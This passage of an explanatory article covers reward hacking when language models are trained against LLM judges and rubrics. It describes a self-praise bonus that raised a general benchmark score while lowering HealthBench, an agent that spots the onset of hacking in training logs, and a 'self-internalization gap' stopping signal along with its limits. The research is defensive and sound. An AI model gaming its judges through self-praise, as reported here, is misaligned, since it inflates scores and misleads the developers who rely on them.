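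Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without it raised the score to 47.4%. Such a decline may not show up on a general test. On the instruction-following task, the self-praising model scored 23.7% on the related benchmark, compared with 33.3% without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares responses.

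In ordinary training, developers don't have a score with the judge's bias removed. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced an agent that looks for the onset of hacking in the training logs, using only the step, prompt, response and score. CHERRL provides known onsets for testing this agent. This kind of detection targets judge errors. Developers can use it to decide when to intervene, but it doesn't correct the judge.

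Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten responses to each of 300 questions with the checklist in view. The program then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same responses without the checklist. If $y$ is such a response, $x$ the question and $C$ the checklist, the self-internalization gap is the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C),$$

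where both terms are averages per token. If they are $-1.2$ and $-0.7$, the gap is $-0.5$. A later gap of $-0.2$ means that the model's ordinary responses have moved closer to those it writes with the checklist. The model has a lot to learn in this respect. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the checklist, about twice the best score of the model trained with the weak judge when it couldn't.

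The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the weak judge's score gave no signal to stop training. But the gap measures how well the model has learned the checklist, so it doesn't measure what the checklist leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the final one.
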